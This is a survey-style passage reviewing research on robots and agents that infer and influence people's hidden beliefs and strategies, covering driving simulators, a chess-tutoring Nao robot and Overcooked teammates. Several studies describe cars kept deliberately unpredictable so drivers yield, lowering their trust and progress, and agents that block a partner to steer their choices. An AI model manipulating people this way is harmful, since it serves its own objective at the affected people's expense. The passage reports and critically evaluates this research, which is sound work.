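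*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* presents the same experiment as a test of a "one-step" simplification, in which the robot considers how its next action will change the hidden variables but looks no further ahead. Here $z$ is the person's reward function and $\phi$ is the person's estimate of the robot's reward. The researchers wrote the human reward function themselves, rather than having the drone infer what people wanted, and noted that participants might not have followed it. In practice the drone alternated between two distances. The study did not include a drone that switched between them at random, with no model of the person, and such a drone might have done as well.

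### Thirty encounters with the full framework

Twenty people then drove a simulated car alongside three versions of the robot car: the Stackelberg car, the same car with random noise in its actions, and a car using the full framework. They met each version 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection, 180 encounters in all. On the highway the robot car tried to slow them down, and at the intersection it tried to cross first.

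In both settings, drivers made less progress with the full framework than with either alternative (p < 0.001), and the car earned more reward. The differences were modest. Judging by the published statistics, the choice of controller accounts for about 14% of the variation in lane progress on the highway and 4% at the intersection, leaving aside differences between people and between successive encounters. For the car's reward, it accounts for about 3% in each setting. The p-values are too small because the analysis treats 600 encounters as if they came from 600 people.

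These tests also compare averages over all 30 encounters, so they do not directly show that influence declined more slowly with the full framework. The recorded paths fit that interpretation, because by the end of the experiment drivers had found ways around the Stackelberg and noisy cars, while the car using the full framework still crossed the intersection ahead of them.

At the intersection, the full framework had fewer crashes than both alternatives, despite its greater influence. On the highway, it had about as many crashes as the noisy car.

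In a survey after each version, people rated the car using the full framework as harder to predict than the other two, and agreed more strongly that they had changed their driving because of it. They found even the noisy car easier to predict, which suggests that what matters to drivers is whether the car will pull out or give way, and that small random movements do not hide this. The survey did not ask whether people trusted the car or liked driving near it.

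### Why unpredictability works, and what it costs

Suppose that a driver gains 10 points by passing the car and loses 100 in a crash. Passing is worth it only if the chance of a crash is below 10%. A driver who has learned that the car always backs off can pass safely every time. If the car holds its course one time in five, the driver should yield. An unpredictable car can therefore make a driver yield in many encounters where it would have backed off.

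This helps the car because it gains from the driver's caution. Being predictable can be better when both sides lose from a misunderstanding. In *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (Karabag, Smith and colleagues, 2023), 24 people drove up to a T-intersection where an autonomous car stopped with a fixed probability. That probability differed across six types of car, and each participant met two types, 15 times each. The car earned 2 points if it went ahead while the driver stopped, earned nothing if it stopped, and lost 8 points if both went ahead. The scores made stopping the driver's best choice if the car stopped more than half the time.

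If drivers had known the probabilities, a car that stopped 60% of the time would have earned 0.8 points per encounter, compared with 0.5 for one that stopped 75% of the time and 0.2 for one that stopped 90% of the time. With real drivers, the 60% car lost points on average and did worse than the other two. Drivers found it harder to judge, and it lost points overall if they went ahead in more than a fifth of encounters. Only about eight people met each type of car, but the result agrees with the mathematical analysis by Karabag and colleagues, in which a leader whose interests partly match the follower's often gains by being easy to predict.

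A car can also keep its influence by making the consequences of ignoring it clear. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) had people play 20 rounds of a game in which two cars met at a one-lane bridge. When the robot car always backed off, most players learned to force their way across even when the robot car had the right of way. Another version of the car honked at players who did this and blocked the bridge for about 18 seconds in the next round, which cost them most of that round's pay. Most players stopped forcing their way across after a few punishments. Of the players who met this version, 73% called their own driving fair, compared with 32% of those who met the car that always backed off. The players yielded because they understood the car's rule, but the horn and the punishment came together, so their separate effects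 are unknown.

By contrast, the unpredictable car in the driving studies kept its influence but left the driver worse off. It earned reward by slowing the driver, whose points came mainly from speed. Drivers also had to keep watching a car whose behaviour they could not learn. They may trust it less, too. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, 30 people gave a car that sought only influence median ratings of 2 out of 7 for both trust and comfort, and gave a car designed to be transparent 5 for both.

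## A merging car that tracks a driver's tactics and beliefs

The cars in that study all used the same controller with different settings. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* keeps the variables $z$ and $\phi$ from *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* but gives each a fixed meaning. In BAIT, $z$ is the weight the driver currently gives to progress and to safety, and $\phi$ is the driver's belief about whether the robot car will yield. Engineers can therefore read the robot's estimates directly, which they cannot do with the embeddings in LILI or RILI, but checking whether those estimates are right is much harder.

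### From belief to driving

The robot car starts ahead of the driver in the neighbouring lane and has to merge in front. The driver's belief $\phi$ about the car runs from 0 (it will push in) to 1 (it will give way). In the model, drivers who expect the car to push in put more weight on safety and tend to brake, while those who expect it to give way put more weight on progress and tend to keep their speed.

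The robot predicts the driver's action $a$ with a Boltzmann model, in which people usually choose actions with low costs but sometimes choose others:

$$\pi(a \mid s, z) \propto \exp\big(-\eta\; z^{\top} c(s,a)\big)$$

Here $c$ lists the costs of the action in situation $s$, $z$ weights them, and $\eta$ sets how consistently the driver picks the action with the lowest weighted cost. BAIT uses five costs, which cover progress, safety, lane position, heading and smooth steering. The weights on progress and safety adapt.

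Suppose keeping speed has a safety cost of 1 and no progress cost, while braking has a progress cost of 1 and no safety cost. With $\eta = 5$, a driver who weights progress at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 keeps their speed with probability 0.88. Swapping the weights lowers that probability to 0.12.

The belief $\phi$ affects the driver's actions only by changing $z$, so it does not appear in this formula. The robot therefore has to infer $\phi$ through $z$, which is also hidden.

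### Two kinds of evidence

BAIT tracks both variables with a particle filter, which maintains many guesses and gives more weight to those that fit the evidence. It has 20 guesses about $\phi$, each with its own set of 50 guesses about $z$. At every step, the guesses about $\phi$ drift slightly, with a 2% chance of a fresh start in case they have all gone wrong. Each guess about $z$ moves halfway towards the weights that the matching belief would produce, with some added noise:

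$$z^{t+1} = z^t + 0.5\,\big(z_{\text{tgt}}(\phi^{t+1}) - z^t\big) + \text{noise}$$

The filter then gives more weight to a guess about $z$ if the Boltzmann model using that guess explains the driver's last five actions, with recent actions counting most. It gives more weight to a guess about $\phi$ if the set of $z$ guesses attached to it explains the actions well.

For $\phi$, the filter also uses geometric evidence, such as the sideways gap between the cars and how fast it is closing. It converts these measurements into a number $y$, which is low if the robot is merging aggressively and high if it is holding back, and takes a moving average:

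$$b^{t} = 0.75\, b^{t-1} + 0.25\, y^{t}$$

If $b$ starts at 0.8 and the robot merges so aggressively that $y$ is 0, $b$ falls to 0.34 after three steps. The filter gives more weight to guesses about $\phi$ that agree with $b$. It uses this evidence only when the robot is ahead and the cars are within 25 metres, so that ordinary driving does not count as a negotiation.

The geometric evidence describes what a driver should conclude from how the cars moved. Given the same motion, $b$ would be the same whether the driver was watching the robot closely or checking a mirror.

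### Planning for certainty or doubt

To choose its actions, the robot generates 100 candidate plans, each five steps long. For each plan, it predicts how the driver would act and how the driver's belief would change, using only its average estimates of $\phi$ and $z$ because running the full filter for every plan would take too long. It then combines the plans, giving more weight to those that score better on its objective. A large penalty effectively rules out any plan with too high a risk of a collision or a failed merge.

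When the cars are close, the planner adds a cost for the belief that each plan would produce in the driver:

$$C = \beta\, C_{\text{infl}} + (1-\beta)\, C_{\text{trust}}$$

$$C_{\text{infl}} = 0.8\,(1-H)^2 + 0.2\,\phi^2, \qquad C_{\text{trust}} = 0.9\,H^2 + 0.1\,(1-\phi)^2$$

$H$ is again the entropy of the driver's belief, in bits. The planner pursues only influence if $\beta = 1$ and only trust if $\beta = 0$. A few values show what each setting favours:

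| Driver's belief that the car will yield, $\phi$ | Influence cost | Trust cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

The influence cost is lowest when the driver thinks the car has about one chance in three of yielding. The trust cost falls to zero when the driver is sure that the car will yield. Neither formula includes an estimate of the driver's trust. The researchers assumed that people would trust a predictable car, and later tested this assumption by asking them.

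A third, adaptive mode switches between the two settings from one merge to the next. It uses the influence-seeking setting if fewer than 60% of the last five merges succeeded or if the estimated $\phi$ is above 0.7, and returns to the trust-seeking setting once neither condition holds.

### Simulated drivers

The researchers ran each controller 30 times with a simulated driver, for 20 merges per run. The driver's lane progress averaged about 1,958 in trust mode and 1,534 in influence mode, which is 22% lower. The adaptive mode fell between them. The influence mode did about as well as a version of the earlier belief-entropy controller.

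This result depends heavily on how the researchers programmed the driver. Based on earlier findings about people, they made the driver cautious when it was unsure ($\phi$ between about 0.21 and 0.79) and aggressive after six steps of being fairly sure ($\phi$ below 0.19 or above 0.81). A robot that kept this driver unsure was therefore bound to gain influence.

The same rule undermines another test, in which the robot tried to make the driver certain that it would not yield. Lane progress was about 1,963, almost the same as in trust mode. The researchers concluded that influence depends on being unpredictable rather than on seeming assertive. But their simulated driver became aggressive whenever it was certain what the car would do, even when it expected the car to push in. A real driver who is sure of that has good reason to brake. At a one-lane bridge, most people learned to yield to the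 robot car that predictably punished them.

### Thirty real drivers

Thirty people then drove with a steering wheel and pedals in the same simulator, completing 20 merges with each of the three modes. Afterwards they rated statements such as "I trusted this AV to behave safely during our interactions" from 1 to 7. The median ratings for all three modes were:

| Mode | Trust | Comfort | Tension or unease |
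|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Adaptive | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Influence | 2 | 2 | 5 |

As in the simulation, drivers made the most progress in trust mode, and their progress rose as they learned to exploit the car's yielding. They made significantly less progress in adaptive mode (p < 0.01). Progress in the adaptive and influence modes did not differ significantly (p = 0.811). The researchers describe the two modes as equally effective, but a study of this size could miss a modest difference.

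Drivers trusted the adaptive car significantly more than the influence car (p = 0.0128, against a threshold of 0.0167), but at least half still rated their trust at 3 or lower, below the middle of the scale. They also found the adaptive car harder to anticipate than the car in trust mode, with median ratings of 4 and 6, respectively. The adaptive mode is therefore a compromise that considerably reduces drivers' trust. The study did not include a car that switched modes on a fixed schedule, so it is unclear whether tracking the driver's belief contributed to the result.

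The researchers also ran the adaptive mode on a real Polaris GEM, a small electric vehicle, with a person driving a second one. The robot merged in ten repeated encounters, and the driver consistently yielded. The test showed that the controller works on a real vehicle, but it included no other controller for comparison. In simulation, each planning step took about 0.11 seconds, which is fast enough for real-time use.

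### What a low error shows

The researchers report that the filter estimated the hidden variables accurately for both simulated and real drivers. They could check the estimates for simulated drivers because they had set the true values. The mean squared error for $z$ was 0.04 to 0.09 for simulated drivers, depending on the mode, and 0.01 to 0.02 for real drivers, so the filter appears to have tracked real drivers' tactics more accurately.

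The likely explanation is the way the researchers obtained the "true" values for real drivers. Nobody can observe a driver's weights or beliefs, so they estimated them afterwards from the recordings. They acknowledge that the actions alone do not determine a unique answer, since $\phi$ affects actions only through $z$. They therefore chose the values $\hat z$ and $\hat\phi$ that minimised

$$\sum_t \Big[-\log \pi(a^t \mid s^t, \hat z^t) + \lambda_z \lVert \hat z^t - z_{\text{tgt}}(\hat\phi^t)\rVert^2 + \lambda_\phi\,(\hat\phi^t - b^t)^2 + \text{smoothness}\Big]$$

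The first term fits the driver's actions, the second ties the weights to the belief, and the third ties the belief to the moving average $b$. All three come from the filter's model, which left out the simulated driver's sudden changes of tactics.

A low error with real drivers therefore shows that the filter, working live with a limited number of guesses, comes close to what the same model gives when fitted to a whole recording. This is a useful check on a fast approximation, but it does not test the model itself. For example, if a driver always brakes for merging cars out of habit, the filter could wrongly attribute the braking to a belief that the robot will push in. The fitted labels could contain the same mistake, in which case the error would still be low.

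For $\phi$, even the agreement between the filter and the labels varied by mode. The researchers also measured it by cross-entropy, which penalises confident errors heavily. With real drivers, it was 0.32 in trust mode, 0.52 in adaptive mode and 0.72 in influence mode. Assuming natural logarithms, the usual convention, a filter that always gave 0.5 would score 0.69, so by this measure the filter did no better in influence mode than a constant guess. That guess is hard to beat when the labels are close to 0.5, and influence mode is meant to keep the driver's belief near that value.

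The predictions of the drivers' paths are better evidence, because the researchers could compare them with where the cars went. The average error was about 0.05 metres one step ahead and 1.2 to 1.3 metres five steps ahead. This supports using $z$ and $\phi$ for forecasting, but to show that $\phi$ helped, the researchers would need to compare these errors with those of a model without a belief variable.

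The same problem arises outside driving. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) point out that any finite record of behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and desires. They argue that without true labels, one cannot tell whether a model has inferred a mental state or only something that correlates with the behaviour. They therefore tested their own model on simulated pedestrians, for whom they had set the preferences and the beliefs about which places were open. BAIT's simulation offers a similar check, but it is an easy one for $\phi$ because the simulated driver updated its belief with the same moving average that the filter uses.

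Researchers can check their estimates of a real person's state by asking the person. In *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2026) had 20 people supervise a self-driving car in a simulator. When the car stopped at certain junctions, drivers rated their trust, the risk of an accident and their mental workload. The researchers fitted a model to the first part of each drive. In the second part, they estimated a range for each driver's state, partly from whether the driver was using the automation, and checked whether that range overlapped with the driver's next self-report.

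It did so at least 75% of the time for 11 drivers, but only half the time for two others. The estimates for two of the drivers with perfect scores covered more than a third of all possible states, which made those successes easy. Still, this check could have failed in a way that BAIT's comparison with fitted labels could not. BAIT could be checked similarly by asking drivers between merges how likely they thought the car was to give way.

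### Weights that change within seconds

In BAIT's model, $z$ resembles a preference but probably changes too quickly to be one. It weights costs as a reward function does, so a driver who weights safety at 0.7 seems to care about safety more than one who weights it at 0.3. But $z$ covers half the distance to a new target in one step, which lasts one second in the simulation, and few people change how much they care about safety that quickly.

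The driver's estimate of the danger is more likely to have changed than their desire to avoid a crash. The safety weight multiplies the safety cost, so reducing the weight from 0.7 to 0.3 lowers the weighted cost by as much as keeping the weight at 0.7 and reducing the perceived danger by 57%. A driver who expects the robot to yield may want to avoid a crash just as much as before but consider one less likely, and BAIT records this as a lower safety weight.

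Unlike a preference estimate, $z$ changes whenever the robot changes the driver's belief. We might learn more about what a driver wants from $z_{\text{tgt}}(\phi)$, the link between belief and weights. For example, some people may brake even when they are sure the other car will yield, while others keep going when they doubt it. BAIT uses the same simple link for everyone, so it has no lasting way to represent these differences and may mistake a cautious person for one who expects an aggressive robot.

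### A robot that teaches people how it moves

Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, also let the designer decide what the hidden variable means. It can be the person's goal, the weights in their reward function or their understanding of how the robot moves. A neural network learns how the variable changes as the person gains experience, and the robot uses these predictions to plan how to change that variable. The training assumes that people act nearly optimally given what they currently believe or want.

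In simulation, the robot could change a person's preferred goal, such as which tray to put an object in. Tian and colleagues note that one could also describe such a person as having a fixed reward and changing subgoals. This description also fits BAIT's drivers, who may always want a quick and safe trip but decide from moment to moment whether to get past the robot first.

The user study focused on people's understanding of how the robot moved, which has a right answer. Participants used hand gestures to steer a robot arm to four points on a table, but the arm had an unfamiliar bias in one direction. The researchers trained the model on data from 12 people and tested it with another 10. In the teaching condition, the robot initially exaggerated the bias so that people would notice it sooner. Participants' commands in this condition were significantly closer to the best possible ones than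 when they learned alone (p = 0.001).

The researchers could not observe what participants understood, so they measured the quality of participants' commands instead. The improvement is consistent with people learning the bias faster, but the robot was contributing half of each movement, which may have made good commands easier to give. An unassisted round afterwards would have been a clearer test. Participants did not report performing better (p = 0.689) or understanding the robot better (p = 0.299), perhaps because each demonstration lasted only about a minute.

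Another risk comes from training the network on the assumption that people act nearly optimally. If they are short-sighted instead, the network will adjust its estimate of their beliefs or goals to account for their actions. Tian and colleagues warn that the robot might then influence people in unintended ways.

### A robot that asks people how they feel

*Leveraging systems and control theory for social robotics* (Marão Patrício and Jamshidnejad, 2026), from Delft University of Technology, relied on self-reports. Ten volunteers solved chess puzzles with a small humanoid robot, Nao, over three sessions. The hidden variables included the belief that a puzzle was difficult, the goals of skipping it or quitting, and the emotions of boredom and frustration. During the first two sessions, participants rated these from 0 to 10 twice per puzzle. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's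 answers, using two thirds of the data and keeping the rest for testing.

The model's mean squared error on the test data was 0.067, with each variable rescaled to run from −1 to 1. This corresponds to a typical error of about 1.3 points out of 10 on the original scale. The researchers compare 0.067 with a maximum possible error of 4, but a model would reach 4 only if it always predicted the opposite extreme. Comparing the model with a simple guess, such as each person's average rating, would better show how much it had learned about changes in people's mental state.

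In the third session, Nao used the model to choose the next puzzle's difficulty and whether to perform a short reward, such as a dance. It picked whichever of the 12 combinations had the lowest predicted total of boredom, frustration, wishes to quit or skip, and distance from moderate difficulty. For comparison, each participant also played with a version of Nao that made these choices at random.

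With the model, participants reported less boredom (by 16% of the full scale, p = 0.009) and slightly less desire to quit or skip puzzles. Frustration hardly changed. When asked to compare the two versions, seven of the ten participants found the model-based one more engaging. In the questionnaires after each interaction, only one of five answers differed significantly. A camera-based measure of engagement also showed no significant difference, though it was poorly suited to people looking at a screen.

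The self-reports tie names such as "boredom" to what participants said they felt, a link that BAIT's $\phi$ lacks. In the third session, Nao still asked for ratings at least every three puzzles and reset its estimates to the answers, so the estimates did not come from the model alone. Marão Patrício and Jamshidnejad found that for some participants the model's predictions became less accurate over longer periods, so a robot that stopped asking might gradually lose track of how the person felt.

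## Learned partner strategies in a cooking game

BAIT and Nao's puzzle sessions used hidden variables whose meanings their designers chose in advance. TALENTS, a program that plays the cooking game Overcooked with a partner, forms its own categories from recorded games. The evidence about it comes from software agents controlling on-screen characters, not from physical robots. These agents cannot accidentally drop a plate or hurt anyone, so the tests concern which task to do next, not how to do it safely.

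In Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. In the simplest version, they carry three onions or tomatoes to a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. They receive the same score and have to divide the work without discussing it. They waste time if both fetch plates, and a cook who stands in a narrow passage blocks the other. An agent that practises only with copies of itself tends to develop habits that fail with other partners. Researchers call the ability to work with a partner the agent has never met "zero-shot coordination".

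### How TALENTS learns types of partner

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) introduced TALENTS in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, a workshop paper posted online in July. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, the longer conference version from that November, adds training details and more simulated tests. It describes the same system and the same study with people, so it does not replicate the first paper's results.

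TALENTS learns without human data. For the version that played with people, the researchers first trained 24 software partners with different rewards. One partner might earn 20 extra points for washing a plate, while another loses 30. The rewards have nine such terms in three groups, covering jobs such as chopping, grilling and delivering. The partners represent every combination within each group. The researchers then recorded 500 to 700 four-minute games.

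A variational autoencoder then learns from the recordings. Its encoder reads 50 time steps of a partner's play, about five seconds, and returns a distribution over an embedding $z$ of eight numbers. Its decoder receives $z$ and the current view of the kitchen, $o_t$, and predicts the partner's actions over the next 50 steps. These are small tasks, such as picking up a plate. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(a_{t:t+H} \mid z, o_t)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

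The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second, with a small weight $\beta$, keeps the embeddings close to a fixed distribution. The decoder is trained to reproduce the partner's behaviour, rather than the robot's rewards as in RILI.

Next, a clustering algorithm divides the embeddings into types. The researchers chose the number of clusters by silhouette score, which is high when points lie much closer to their own cluster than to the next one. This gave 11 clusters for a kitchen with an open layout. An agent trained with 11 clusters scored 866 points, compared with 651 for one cluster and 649 for 16. Four clusters gave only 620, less than one cluster did, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

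Finally, the researchers train the cooperator, the agent that will play with people. For each practice game, the software picks a cluster and samples a $z$ from it, which the decoder uses to choose the partner's actions. The cooperator receives the cluster as input and learns which actions to favour with that type of partner. For example, if the partner washes plates, it can learn not to use the sink.

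### Following a change of strategy

With a new partner, TALENTS has to infer the cluster. It gives each of the $K$ clusters a weight $w_c$ and compares the cluster's prediction with what the partner does. If cluster $c$ gave the partner's action $a$ a probability of $p_c(a)$, the weights change in two steps:

$$\tilde w_c = \frac{w_c\, p_c(a)^{\eta}}{\sum_j w_j\, p_j(a)^{\eta}}, \qquad w_c^{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

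The first step is Bayes' rule if $\eta = 1$, and a more cautious version of it if $\eta$ is smaller. The second step takes a fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight and shares it equally among the clusters. This is the fixed-share rule from *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998). *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (Koolen and van Erven, 2010) interprets it as a Bayesian update in which, with probability $\alpha$, the process starts again from the original weights.

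Suppose there are three clusters, for partners who mostly cook, mostly wash plates or mostly deliver. Each gives a probability of 0.8 to its own kind of action and 0.1 to each of the others. The weights start out equal, with $\eta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. After one cooking action, Bayes' rule gives weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and sharing changes them to 0.753, 0.123 and 0.123. The partner cooks three more times and then switches to washing plates. The weight on the washing cluster develops as follows:

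| Actions so far | Plain Bayesian update | Fixed share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cooking | 0.0002 | 0.04 |
| 4 cooking, 1 washing | 0.002 | 0.25 |
| 4 cooking, 2 washing | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| 4 cooking, 3 washing | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 4 cooking, 4 washing | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 4 cooking, 5 washing | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Washing gets the highest weight after two washing actions with fixed share and after five with the plain update. Under both rules, each washing action multiplies the odds of washing against cooking by eight before any sharing. But the plain update starts from odds of 1 to 4,096, because every earlier cooking action still counts in full. With fixed share, no weight can fall below 0.033, and the odds start at about 1 to 24. If the partner had cooked 100 times first, the plain update would need 101 washing actions and fixed share would still need two.

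The disadvantage is that the agent's confidence stays limited. The weight on cooking stays at about 0.92 however long the partner cooks, and two unusual actions in a row are enough to change which cluster has the highest weight.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* lists much stronger sharing, with $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\eta = 0.2$. When the weights are nearly equal, evidence from five updates ago counts about 8% as much as the newest evidence. The settings also include a limit of 1. If this applies to each cluster's loss, $-\log p_c(a)$, even a cluster that predicts perfectly would hold only about 13% of the weight among 11 clusters. TALENTS follows the cluster with the most weight, so a small lead is enough. But its estimate depends mostly on the partner's latest few actions, so it is closer to a guess about the current job than to a lasting description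 of the person.

The researchers tested fixed share by switching to a different software partner halfway through a game. An otherwise identical agent without sharing kept responding to the first partner's type and earned less in the second half. The researchers also argue that with an unfamiliar partner, TALENTS should do no worse than the best response to the most similar known type. However, the mathematical guarantee for fixed share limits errors in predicting actions, not losses in team score, so a cluster may predict a new partner's actions well and still lead the cooperator to respond badly.

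### Scores with software partners and with people

The researchers compared TALENTS with two other agents. One, the "best-response" agent, simply learned to play well with the whole group of training partners. The other, GAMMA, also practised with partners generated from a learned embedding, but did not sort them into types. With 12 new software partners, the versions trained on the 24 partners described above scored as follows:

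| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

TALENTS clearly led in the open kitchen, but in the ring kitchen it only matched the best-response agent. In a preliminary comparison with more methods, TALENTS averaged 606 points, while E3T, an agent that predicts its partner's actions without clusters, averaged 549. That gap is about one and a half times its standard error, which is too small to establish that TALENTS is better.

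In the forced-coordination kitchen, the layout largely determines who does what. The researchers suggest that TALENTS practised with too many ineffective partners there and so rarely earned a reward to learn from. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) makes the same criticism of latent-strategy methods in general. During training, its agent receives a bonus when play starts to resemble that of higher-scoring teams. In a study with 30 people, the agent significantly outscored both alternatives, including GAMMA, in two of six combinations of kitchen and team size. The study did not compare it with TALENTS. People still trusted machine teammates less than human ones.

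For the TALENTS user study, Li and colleagues recruited 119 people online. Each person played three four-minute rounds in one kitchen (open, hallway or forced coordination), one round with each agent in random order. The researchers slowed the agents to human speed. Teams scored significantly more with TALENTS than with either other agent (F(2,166) = 5.76, p = 0.003). People also rated TALENTS higher than the best-response agent for fluency (p = 0.02) and trust (p = 0.04), but the researchers report no such difference between TALENTS and GAMMA.

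The researchers plotted the average scores without listing them, but the test statistics imply that the choice of agent accounts for about 6% of the variation in score, leaving aside stable differences between people. The degrees of freedom imply that only 86 people remained in the analysis of scores and 64 in the analysis of ratings, after the researchers removed inactive players and those who failed attention checks. The result is reasonable evidence for a modest benefit, but it does not show how much of that benefit came from tracking changes in strategy, because nobody played with a version of TALENTS that lacked fixed share.

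Li's master's thesis, *From Following to Leading* (2026), reports the same study and adds ChefBench, a harder version of the game. ChefBench elicited a much wider range of strategies than earlier versions and showed a large performance gap between human teams and agent teams.

### Partners who adapt in return

TALENTS trains with partners that keep the same $z$ for a whole game. These partners react to what is happening in the kitchen but, unlike people, do not change strategy in response to the cooperator. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) examined how much this matters in a version of Overcooked where two players have to settle on one of three salads without communicating. Existing adaptive agents succeeded about 95% of the time with fixed partners. With software partners that adapted to them, LILI succeeded 44% of the time and the best of the other agents 56%.

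Biswas and colleagues first trained partners to adapt to fixed players, then froze those partners and trained the final agent with them. This raised LILI's success rate to 68%. It also raised another latent-based method's success rate from 35% to 92%, higher than the 82% their own design achieved. The choice of training partners therefore seems to matter at least as much as the design of the encoder.

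The final agent learned to commit to a salad first, and when it did, its software partner followed 84% of the time. In games with 25 people, it completed 79.6% of deliveries, compared with 52.0% for PACE, the strongest existing agent (p = 0.024). Its success rate rose over consecutive games with the same person, while PACE's stayed flat.

An agent may not need a trained partner latent. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write game-playing programs and improve them by testing each program against copies of itself. In one kitchen of the Overcooked V2 benchmark, where partners have to establish a convention during play, programs that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote in separate sessions averaged 172 points together, while the best earlier method in the comparison averaged 6. Some of the programs contain explicit models of how a partner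 will respond, which a person can read, unlike an embedding. The comparison did not include TALENTS, and no people played Overcooked with the programs.

### Moving people to a better joint plan

TALENTS looks for the best response to what its partner is already doing. If the partner has a poor plan, it may be better to influence the partner to change it. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained agents to do this in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using only recordings of people playing together. Offline reinforcement learning estimates the value of actions from a fixed set of recordings, with no further practice. Their version lowers its estimates for actions that are missing from the recordings, because there is no evidence of where those actions lead.

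The method can combine parts of different recorded games. In one, a player puts a plate on a counter. In another, a player picks up a nearby plate. From these, the agent can learn that leaving a plate beside its partner will probably get the partner to serve the soup. In one test, the team earned double when the human delivered the soup. The agent used this strategy there without needing a partner latent, even though no recorded player had used it.

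To achieve longer-lasting influence, Hong and colleagues added a latent representation of the person's strategy. An encoder turns the last four states of the game into eight numbers, and a decoder predicts the person's next move from them. Unlike LILI's latent strategy, this embedding can change during a game, but a penalty discourages abrupt changes from one step to the next. The training data for each kitchen were 20 games in which one player knew that all-tomato soups earned double and the other knew only that they were missing some information.

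The resulting agent stood in the way when its partner headed for the onions and went back to its own work once the partner turned to the tomatoes. Ten people played with this agent and several alternatives, with 30 games per method in each kitchen. Teams scored higher on average with this agent than with one that had no latent representation, one that received the same history but did not learn a separate latent representation, or a version of LILI adapted to recorded data.

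Hong and colleagues then paired every agent with a program that always picked onions. All the agents did about equally well, which is good evidence that the advantage with people came from changing what the people did. The researchers also point out that teams earned more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. This is weaker evidence, because no soup is ready when a game begins and people get better with practice.

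In this task, "better" means a higher score under a rule the experimenters chose. The latent predicts the person's next move, so it can indicate that someone is about to fetch an onion, but not whether they are doing so because they like onions or because they have not heard about the bonus. Blocking might help someone who does not know about the bonus and annoy someone who has another reason for choosing onions. Hong and colleagues warn that an agent with the wrong objective could make people do worse, citing recommendation systems that waste users' time.

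### Role, skill or taste

TALENTS' clusters most likely represent the job a partner is doing at the moment, because the training partners differed mainly in the jobs that earned them points and the encoder sees only about five seconds of play. The open kitchen has 11 clusters for 24 training partners, so the clusters cannot correspond to individual partners. A partner may even move from one cluster to another when it finishes chopping and starts delivering.

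Skill could also affect the clusters. In some of the simulated tests, the researchers included training partners saved one third and two thirds of the way through their training, so a cluster might represent clumsy play. Among people, a beginner may stick to washing plates because it is easy, while an expert may do it because nobody else has. Both could end up in the same cluster, although the beginner might need more help.

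The evidence that the clusters represent preferences is the weakest. The software partners have known preferences, in the sense that the researchers set their rewards, so one could check whether $z$ recovers them, as Rabinowitz and colleagues did for their agents' favourite objects. To test this with people, one could move the sink, as was done with the bins in the tower task, and see whether they still wash plates. The TALENTS questionnaires covered workload, fluency, trust, coordination and satisfaction, but not which jobs people would have liked to do.

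## Robots that act so that people reveal their goals

TALENTS learns about a partner from whatever happens during the game, and its clusters probably represent jobs rather than goals. In other methods, the hidden variable is defined from the start as the person's goal or reward, and the robot chooses actions that prompt the person to reveal it. These robots influence people partly to get information, whereas LILI influenced its partner so that it would earn more task reward.

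### Nudging a driver to test their attention

A driver who wants to change lanes may edge towards the next lane to see how the car there reacts. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) gave a robot car this tactic to find out whether the other driver was attentive or distracted. An attentive driver brakes or speeds up to avoid the car, while a distracted one may carry on.

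The hidden variable $g$ has two values, attentive and distracted, each with its own reward function. The researchers learned a general driver's reward function from demonstrations in a simulator, then reduced its weight on avoiding collisions to model distraction. Like BAIT's safety weight, this weight partly represents what the driver has noticed rather than what they want.

For each manoeuvre the car might make, the model predicts how each kind of driver would respond, and Bayes' rule gives the belief that would follow. The car looks for the plan $u$ with the largest expected information gain, which is the expected fall in the entropy of its belief:

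$$u^* = \arg\max_u\ \mathbb{E}_g\big[H(b_0) - H(b_N)\big]$$

Here $b_0$ is the present belief and $b_N$ is the belief at the end of the plan. Suppose the two kinds of driver are equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the car stays in its lane, attentive drivers slow down with probability 0.2 and distracted drivers with probability 0.1. Seeing what the driver does then lowers the entropy by about 0.014 bits on average. If the car nudges in, the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.2. A driver who slows down is then attentive with probability 0.82, and one who does not is attentive with probability 0.11. Seeing the response now lowers the entropy by about 0.40 bits on average, nearly 30 times as much.

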